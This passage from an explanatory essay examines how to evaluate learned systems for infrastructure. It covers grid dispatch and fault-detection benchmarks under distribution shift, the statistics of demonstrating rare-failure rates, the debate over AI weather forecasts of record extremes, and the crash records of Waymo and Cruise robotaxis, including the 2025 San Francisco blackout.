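The "practical" standard of physical consistency used to judge each solution is lenient, since it allows the power at the buses to be wrong by up to about twice the typical load. Even so, only 18.0% of the solutions from one model, a graph transformer, met it when the layout changed. None met it when both the layout and demand changed, though part of that drop is because the second test used only the 20 most altered layouts.

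Models that receive the grid layout as an input can do better. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested such models on line outages absent from their training. Their cost gaps remained comparable to the 3–4% of the conventional DC approximation, but their limit violations grew. That may be acceptable for a planning study, but a control room would have to correct the solutions before using them.

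### Deciding when to disconnect a line

EvEMTBench tests whether learned models could do parts of the job of a protective relay, which acts too fast for a person to correct it. The benchmark uses simulated current and voltage recordings from four grids with voltages from 20 to 345 kilovolts: a European medium-voltage network, a 110-kilovolt network designed for protection studies, the 39-bus New England system and a simple grid with a double line.

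For fault detection, the model labels each 50-millisecond window as faulty or fault-free. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on faulty windows and its accuracy on fault-free windows. On the normal test, the selected models scored between about 0.83 and 0.95.

The shifted test keeps each grid's layout but uses one fixed operating state and a planned series of events that differ from those in training. On the double-line grid, the selected model scored 0.499 using measurements from one end of the line. A simple rule that reports a fault when the current passes a threshold scored 0.916. The simple rule also scored higher on the New England system, with 0.914 against 0.886.

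How Oelhaf and colleagues selected the models helps explain the collapse. For each combination of grid and measurements, they took the learned model that did best on held-back data from the familiar conditions. In eight of twelve combinations this was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that here used summary figures such as the average and maximum current. In several of those eight, the model that had done best under familiar conditions scored only about 0.50 on the shifted test. Where they had selected a neural network that reads the whole waveform, the score generally stayed high, at about 0.99 throughout the 110-kilovolt grid.

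Balanced accuracy doesn't show what kind of failure this was. The failing models flagged almost every window as a fault, so they classified nearly all the faults correctly and almost none of the fault-free windows. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates, which here is about 0.5. A model that never flagged anything would also score 0.5. On a real grid, a model that flags almost everything would disconnect healthy lines, cutting off customers or pushing more power onto neighbouring lines, while one that flags nothing would leave a fault damaging equipment. An operator needs to know the rates of missed trips and needless trips separately, because each needs a different remedy.

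The separate rates also show that, on the normal test, the selected models missed about 19% to 26% of the faulty windows on the medium-voltage and double-line grids. A model may still catch the fault in the next window, which starts 5 milliseconds later, but any delay matters in protection. The false-alarm rate covers only the moments before and after a fault, so even a perfect rate wouldn't show that the model ignores routine switching, a likely cause of needless trips.

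A shifted test can also be easier than the normal one. On the double-line grid, with measurements from both ends of the line, the average error in locating a fault fell from 16.1% of the line's length on the normal test to 5.2% on the shifted one. The shifted test had faults at only five positions and a fixed operating state, so the lower error isn't evidence of robustness. A vendor's claim that its product passed an "out-of-distribution" test therefore means little until the vendor explains what changed.

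Models trained on other grids usually detected faults well but located them poorly. Their balanced accuracy in detection was usually about 0.87 to 0.98, although it dropped to 0.50 for some models when the grids' voltage levels were far apart. When they located faults using measurements from one end of the line, the error was 27% to 34% of the line's length, about the same as always guessing the average position. Further training on the new grid helped, but the result was usually no better than training on that grid's data from the start, so a vendor's record elsewhere is a poor substitute for local data.

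### Stress tests, retraining and conventional tools

All these failures came to light in tests, and operators can run similar tests before installation for changes they can foresee. A utility knows which lines it will take out for repair, for example, and can simulate a winter peak. But the random forest's failure would have been hard to predict from its normal scores, and even afterwards Oelhaf and colleagues could only suggest a cause. Stress tests are more useful when they combine changes, since a cold spell can raise demand and damage lines on the same day.

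Retraining is a partial remedy. Models that Oelhaf and colleagues trained at 345 kilovolts identified the fault type on lower-voltage grids with a balanced accuracy of only 0.27 to 0.36. Further training on those grids raised this to between 0.66 and 0.83. Retraining has worked less well for dispatch models. Afrin and Ardakanian report that adding stressed cases to the training data did not consistently restore feasibility in their earlier benchmark. When Liu, Stiasny and colleagues trained the graph transformer on a mixture of all 50 layouts, the share of solutions that met the practical standard rose only from 18.0% to 19.3%, although the share that met a looser standard rose from 78.5% to 94.9%. Retraining also requires data from the new conditions, which may not exist until the system has operated under them.

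The reply's strongest point is that conventional tools also rest on assumptions that can fail. The solver in the recovery step failed in more than a tenth of the 300-bus cases. Operators who need a fast answer often use the DC approximation even though it leaves out part of the physics. The simple current threshold that did well in the shifted test assumes that a fault draws a large current, and inverters undermine that assumption. An operator that required a learned model to work under every possible condition would be holding it to a standard that its existing equipment doesn't meet.

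Engineers can state the assumption behind the threshold in one sentence and check it whenever a solar farm applies to connect. The developers of a learned detector may not know which features of the current it relies on, so they can't tell which new connection calls for another test. A check against the grid's current limits is therefore valuable even when the model has scored well, because it doesn't depend on the model having been trained on similar conditions.

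## Average scores and rare, severe failures

A system can do well in nearly every hour but fail in the most important one, and its average score may hardly change. Suppose an operator compares two demand forecasts over the same 100 hours. Forecast A is wrong by 1% in 99 of them and 15% too low in the peak hour, when demand reaches 1,000 megawatts. Its average error is 1.14%. Forecast B is wrong by 2% every hour. A has the lower average error, and it even has the lower root-mean-square error (1.8% against 2%), which gives large errors more weight.

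The operator schedules enough generation to meet the forecast plus a 10% reserve. In the peak hour, forecast A predicts 850 megawatts, so the operator has 935 available and falls 65 short of demand. Forecast B predicts at least 980, and the reserve easily covers the remaining demand.

### Expected loss

To choose between the forecasts, the operator has to put a price on the errors. The expected loss is the probability of each possible case times its consequence, summed over all the cases:

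expected loss = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

Say that each percentage point of error costs €1,000 an hour in balancing, and that each megawatt-hour customers go without costs them €10,000.

| Forecast | Loss in an ordinary hour | Loss in the peak hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | €665,000 | 0.99 × €1,000 + 0.01 × €665,000 = €7,640 |
| B | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |

Forecast B is much cheaper, although A does better on both average scores. At these prices, A becomes the cheaper forecast if the bad hour occurs less than once in 664 hours, or about four weeks. The operator could also keep A and raise the reserve to 20%, which would cover the peak, and then weigh the cost of the extra reserve against the benefit of A's smaller errors.

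The test gives only a very rough estimate of how often bad hours occur. If the hours are independent, one bad hour in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency of one in 18 to about one in 4,000. Forecast B is far better at one end of that range, and A is better at the other.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Often a test contains no severe failures, and the vendor presents the clean record as evidence of safety. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate is the one that would give a clean record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

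The dispatch benchmark by Liu, He and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new cases. A method that broke no limit in any of them could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3/n for a test of n cases. An operator who recalculates the dispatch every five minutes does so 288 times a day, so a 0.3% rate would mean almost one failure a day. After a clean record of any length, an average of three failures is still possible over the next period of the same length. If the test does contain one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs a test more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

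Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Less severe crashes are far more common, so driverless taxis' rates of those crashes become informative much sooner.

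Some equipment has to meet a much stricter target. Failures that could bring down an airliner are usually required to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly show that software meets such a target. They also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote. The combination is only as reliable as hoped if the programs fail independently, and confirming this would take just as much testing.

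Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if all someone knows about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing, so a thousand hours without failure is poor evidence that it will last a century.

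These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. A thousand copies of one fault detector don't provide a thousand independent trials during an ice storm, because whatever confuses one will probably confuse the rest. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause. Retraining changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts from zero after every update.

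Developers reply that test hours are not their only evidence. They know how earlier versions performed, have inspected the design, and can simulate a thousand ice storms rather than wait for them. This evidence can greatly shorten testing. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a controller has no serious fault, and think that any such fault would cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours. If the controller then runs for 3,000 hours without failing, the probability of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%. The expected failure rate is then about one in 180,000 hours, whereas the rule of three alone could only rule out rates above one in 1,000.

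But the result depends heavily on the second belief. A fault that causes a failure once in a million hours would almost certainly stay hidden for 3,000 hours, so the clean run would leave the probability of such a fault at nearly 10%. Littlewood and Strigini argued that anyone who reaches a very strong conclusion after a short test must have believed most of it beforehand. Simulation has a related limit, because it covers only the storms that the engineers thought of and is only as accurate as their model of them.

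Many infrastructure decisions don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because a reserve or a simple backup device absorbs the error. Suppose harm occurs only when an AI system and an independent backup both fail. If the AI system fails once in 1,000 times and the backup once in 10,000, both fail together once in ten million. Developers can support the two separate rates with about 3,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure, while testing the combination directly would take about 30 million. They also need evidence that the two fail independently, since a flood can disable a controller and its backup in the same basement.

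### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers far more rare events to test on than most fields, because every place on Earth has its own records. Forecasts also matter directly to infrastructure. Flood warnings depend on rain forecasts, and Ennis, Barnes and colleagues (2025) note in *Turning Up the Heat* that heat waves raise energy demand and make blackouts more likely. If the forecast is too cool, a grid operator will probably schedule too little power.

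Physics-based weather models solve equations of atmospheric motion. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and they cost far less to run. Most leading AI models now have better average scores than the physics-based models. A dispute ran through 2026 over whether they also do well in weather more extreme than any in their training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each grid cell on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: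 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. There is somewhat less independent evidence than these counts suggest, because a single heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate almost everywhere, and its lead was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the intensity of those that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so an operator who bought two of them as a safeguard would get less protection than expected.

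Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on AI models alone for early warnings, and that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside them. Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026).

### Why an averaged forecast mutes extremes

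The main reply came in October. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

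Suppose that tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 42°C and an 80% chance of reaching 36°C, and that the local record is 40°C. A forecast of f degrees has an expected squared error of

0.2 × (42 − f)² + 0.8 × (36 − f)²

The expected squared error is smallest at f = 37.2, where it is 5.76, compared with 28.8 for a forecast of 42. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to predict 37.2°C, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. That temperature won't occur and is well below the record. On days that reach 42°C, the forecast is 4.8 degrees too low. If the hotter outcome were 44°C, the model's forecast would be 6.4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the size of the record, as Zhang and colleagues observed, without any failure to extrapolate.

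The August 2011 heat wave in the southeastern United States, one of those in the study by Ennis and colleagues, fits this explanation. A week ahead, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both forecast temperatures that were too low, while an American physics-based model got the heat wave's intensity about right. Both AI models had trained on data that included this heat wave, so their errors can't be due to unfamiliar weather.

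However, averaging doesn't fully explain why HRES did better on the record days. In the example, a simulation that produced 42°C one time in five and 36°C otherwise would have an average squared error of 28.8 on those days, compared with 23.0 for the constant forecast of 37.2°C. A single simulation with the same information should therefore do worse than the average even on record days. Since HRES did better, it must either have had more information about the coming weather or have predicted extremes too often.

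Predicting extremes too readily is an advantage in a test that covers only record-breaking weather. Someone who forecast 42°C every day would score perfectly on the days that reached it, and the false alarms on other days wouldn't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it and also compared the models using measures that count false alarms. HRES still outperformed the AI models. But they scored HRES and most of the AI models against different estimates of the true weather, which matters a great deal.

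### Testing probabilities instead of single numbers

Forecasting centres usually run an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of 50 simulations exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and averaging doesn't mute their extremes in the same way, because each simulation is one possible outcome.

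Wessel and colleagues tested two of these AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than any member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted. For WeatherNext2, the range was 9% to 17%. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any physics-based member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

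That comparison makes the physics-based ensemble look worse than it would in practice. Weather services normally correct its output statistically, using its past errors. After a standard correction, only 9% to 16% of the records were above every member, which is about as good as WeatherNext2. The measure includes only records that occurred, so an ensemble can score better on it by spreading its members too widely. The corrected ensemble seems to have done this somewhat, since it predicted about 39% more records than there were.

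The Brier score avoids this weakness. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all days, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it doesn't. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble, WeatherGen 21% better, and the corrected physics-based ensemble 14% better. The AI models therefore still have an advantage on this fairer test, but it is much smaller than the share of missed records suggests.

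Results also depend on what evaluators accept as the true weather. No one measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators use estimates that combine observations with a weather model. Two such estimates are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most AI models train, and the starting state of ECMWF's operational forecast. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records and the operational data about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appear in both.

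When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the operational data, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, which their developers had adjusted to those data, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble. Their results against ERA5 were mixed. In 2020, an earlier model trained only on ERA5 scored clearly best against ERA5 and worst against the operational data. So part of each model's score reflects how closely it reproduces the data set it learned from.

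Readings from 5,778 weather stations help settle this, because neither AI model trained on them directly. For station records three to three and a half days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 10% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. But 50% to 52% of these records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. This is probably partly because a grid cell smooths out local peaks. Still, an operator with equipment at one site who relied on either AI ensemble would have had no warning of about half the records.

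### How far beyond the record

The larger danger to a transformer is a temperature far above the old record, since one only a tenth of a degree above it adds little strain. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, also for 2022, using thresholds set further and further past the old record, up to two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. Its main score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold and includes days when nothing extreme happened, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses.

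The AI ensembles' two-day heat forecasts, scored against ERA5, were 18% to 34% better at the old record and 55% to 62% better at the furthest threshold. At ten days, their advantage at the old record shrank to between 2% and 10%.

The AI ensembles' growing advantage is weaker evidence about the most extreme heat than it seems. Only 28 cases passed the most extreme heat threshold, and some may belong to the same heat wave. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 real cases, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since each one might lead an operator to buy unneeded reserves, but it is weak evidence that the forecast will be right when extreme heat arrives.

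The evidence for AI forecasts is better for cold. On the 203 real cases colder than the most extreme threshold, all four AI ensembles forecast two days ahead more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext2 had about half its error. That is useful to grids where demand peaks in winter.

When Van Velthoven and colleagues used the operational data instead of ERA5, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage for heat at the old record, though most regained it further out. They suggest the choice of data may explain part of the AI ensembles' advantage. Because they took the records from ERA5, any systematic difference between ERA5 and the physics-based model's own climate could count as forecast error.

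### What each metric charges for a mistake

Zhang himself co-wrote one of the October papers, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora. They returned to single-number forecasts but scored them all against the same data for 2022. HRES generally scored better when they looked only at records that had occurred, as it had in the earlier study, but the AI models scored better at longer lead times on a squared-error measure that also counts false alarms.

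This is because HRES predicts many more records. The figures below, calculated from the paper's miss and false-alarm rates, show what an operator would have received for every 100 actual records, over lead times from one to ten days.

| Record | HRES: correct warnings | HRES: false alarms | Aurora: correct warnings | Aurora: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53 | 99 | 27 | 11 |
| Cold | 51 | 43 | 35 | 10 |
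| Wind | 38 | 62 | 10 | 5 |

For heat, HRES gives 26 more correct warnings than Aurora but also 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed record costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. On these figures, a utility that could lose transformers in a heat wave would probably choose HRES, while one that sends out expensive crews after every warning might prefer Aurora.

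Each metric weights false alarms against misses, whether or not the evaluator intended it to. The test on actual records does not penalise false alarms at all. The squared-error score that favoured the AI models penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues warn that this score may be the wrong one where missing a hazard is the worse mistake, as it usually is for infrastructure.

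Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's had the least. The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted a record, so an operator could also compensate by lowering the alarm threshold and issuing a heat warning whenever Aurora forecasts a temperature within, say, two degrees of the record.

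Probability forecasts make it straightforward to account for the different costs of misses and false alarms. If a miss costs L and a false alarm costs C, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above C ÷ (C + L). If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) uses 30% for heavy rain because failing to act generally costs more, which amounts to treating a miss as about 2.3 times as costly as a false alarm. If flooding a substation cost 19 times as much as closing its flood gates needlessly, the operator should close them when the probability of flooding is above 5%. This only works if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, which a good average score doesn't guarantee.

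### What is settled for each hazard

Zhang and colleagues' finding on heat holds for the single-number models they tested, which predict too few records and temperatures that are too low when a record is broken. It doesn't extend to AI forecasting in general. The best AI ensembles are at least competitive with the physics-based one on heat records, and ahead of it when judged against station readings. The size of their lead is uncertain, as is their performance in heat far beyond the old record. Wessel and colleagues, Van Velthoven and colleagues and the October paper by Biegert and colleagues all tested 2022, so their partial agreement is not three independent confirmations. For cold, the ensemble evidence also favours AI, but it comes mainly from Van Velthoven and colleagues.

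The results for wind are less favourable to AI. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that three of their four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble at the old record, while the fourth, a deliberately small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse than it two days ahead. Ten days ahead and at the furthest threshold, only one of the four still beat the physics-based ensemble on both of the scores they used. They also repeated the earlier comparison of single-number forecasts for 2020 with different reference data. The ranking for temperature reversed, but HRES still had smaller errors on actual wind records whichever data they used. A grid operator who expects storm damage to lines therefore has good reason to keep a physics-based forecast.

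A tropical cyclone forecast can get the storm's position right and its strength wrong. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 41 cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within the storm. Yet FGN and GenCast both underestimated the peak wind speed at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

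A utility could use the AI forecast to decide where to station repair crews, but should be wary of using its wind speeds to judge whether pylons will hold. Developers may be able to correct the speeds, since the AI models reproduced the relationship between wind and air pressure well. The study included only storms that became hurricane-strength cyclones, so it can't show how often the models predict a cyclone that never forms. The lead in tracking belongs to particular AI models. In TCBench, another benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

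The evidence is thinnest for extreme rain, on which flood warnings depend. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, and Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) included 24-hour rainfall in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, fitted to the same data they used to score the forecasts. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, contained the most information about extremes in most of the settings tested. These results show what a forecast could achieve after an ideal correction, which no flood service has in advance. The grid cells were also about 165 kilometres wide at the equator, far too coarse to show which river valley the rain will fall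 in.

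## Comparing machines with people: driverless taxis

The argument for delegation also assumes that the comparison between machine and person is fair. Driverless taxis are a good test of this because police have recorded human crashes for decades, and Waymo, which Alphabet owns, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but during a blackout in December 2025 they delayed an ambulance and got in the way of fire crews.

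### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, driverless cars and human drivers have to be driving on similar roads in similar conditions. Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company could therefore make its Phoenix cars look about four times safer by comparing them with San Francisco drivers instead of Phoenix drivers.

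Analysts also have to count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each driver, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with the one crash in 200 miles. Waymo uses this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

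The comparison also depends on which human drivers are the baseline. Suppose drunk drivers cover 5% of the miles and have 30% of the crashes. Everyone else has 70% of the crashes on 95% of the miles, so the sober crash rate is 26% below the average. A machine that crashed 20% less often than the average driver would still crash more often than a sober one. The average is the right baseline for asking whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer. For a control room, where dispatchers work sober, a trained and alert operator is a better baseline.

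Finally, the comparison has to include all the work the driver did, including the parts that were never measured. Drivers pull aside for ambulances, follow a police officer's hand signals and wait behind school buses. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Driving past a stopped school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone.

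### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
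| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are rough calculations from Waymo's published totals. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human baseline. The last row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo takes its human baseline from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. An earlier version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025),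 was peer-reviewed and covered 56.7 million miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. They had to deal with a large difference in reporting, because for most of that period federal rules required companies to report any contact, while human drivers often don't report even a dented door.

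The result depends heavily on how analysts handle this difference in reporting. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million. Without adjustment, Waymo's rate was over 80% higher. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every Waymo crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 25 of them to the police and might have reported another 39. Counting all 64, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Counting only the 25 clear cases, it was 88% lower. For injury crashes, they found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

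The companies write the crash descriptions, which is a weakness of this method. Jang (2026) used a language model to sort such descriptions in the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and found that at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed had descriptions that didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that particular error by counting every crash with a recorded deployment as reportable.

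Tow counts can also mislead, because a company may tow a barely damaged car that can no longer drive itself. When Jang classed every crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless cars had no serious reversing crashes.

### How much the criticisms matter

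Waymo estimates that San Francisco's human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts its cars serve, while the IIHS team used uncorrected police reports from the whole urban area. As a result, Waymo calculates that its cars reduce injury crashes there by 90%, and the IIHS team calculates about 76%. The IIHS baseline includes suburban streets, which are a poor match for downtown traffic, so it may understate the cars' advantage. But an operator should be wary of any human error rate that can differ fivefold between two careful studies.

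Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66% of serious crashes for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars of all companies, and 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. They can't explain why Waymo's rate of airbag deployments is also 82% lower, because, as Waymo points out, its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

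Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare Waymo with people who also drive on faster roads. Both studies exclude freeways, but that only partly answers his objection, because about 48% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes.

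Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could give Waymo another unfair advantage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than that of American drivers. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. But two crashes are consistent with a true rate from one per 18 million miles to one per more than 500 million. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure includes the miles of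 every vehicle in a fatal crash, while Waymo's includes only the miles of its own cars. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets is strong. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the reduction is so large that some of it would remain even if most of the criticisms were right. Compared with the hypothetical sober drivers described above, an 82% reduction would shrink only to about 76%. The result applies to the cars together with the remote staff who advise them, since the cars never operated without that help.

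### What Cruise's figures left out

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, also published figures in 2023 in which its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled about 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian with it, as Zipper recounts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

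Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous with a person under the car, so a driver has to tell the two situations apart after the impact. A collision rate doesn't measure this skill, because this crash would have counted as one collision whether the car stayed still or dragged someone. A rate that included only the crashes Cruise caused might have left this one out, since another driver hit the pedestrian first.

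Outsiders couldn't properly check Cruise's figures either. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo had suitable public mileage data. The figures also depended on Cruise's own reports, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the October crash.

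### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at the peak. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. On one day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and for the first few hours they had little trouble. Then the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at intersections.

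Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission show what happened next. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), gives the account of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | The first firefighters reach the burning substation. They have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
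| About 5:00 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about a car blocking an ambulance. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a street near a working fire. Ten minutes later, one is still on hold. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars. |
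| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog forms. Ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, almost no car waits long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The newest request will then take 15 minutes to reach a worker, even though each worker is as fast as before. An average response time measured on ordinary days would not reveal this delay.

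Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the other cars. The percentage doesn't measure how long each car blocked the road before it moved.

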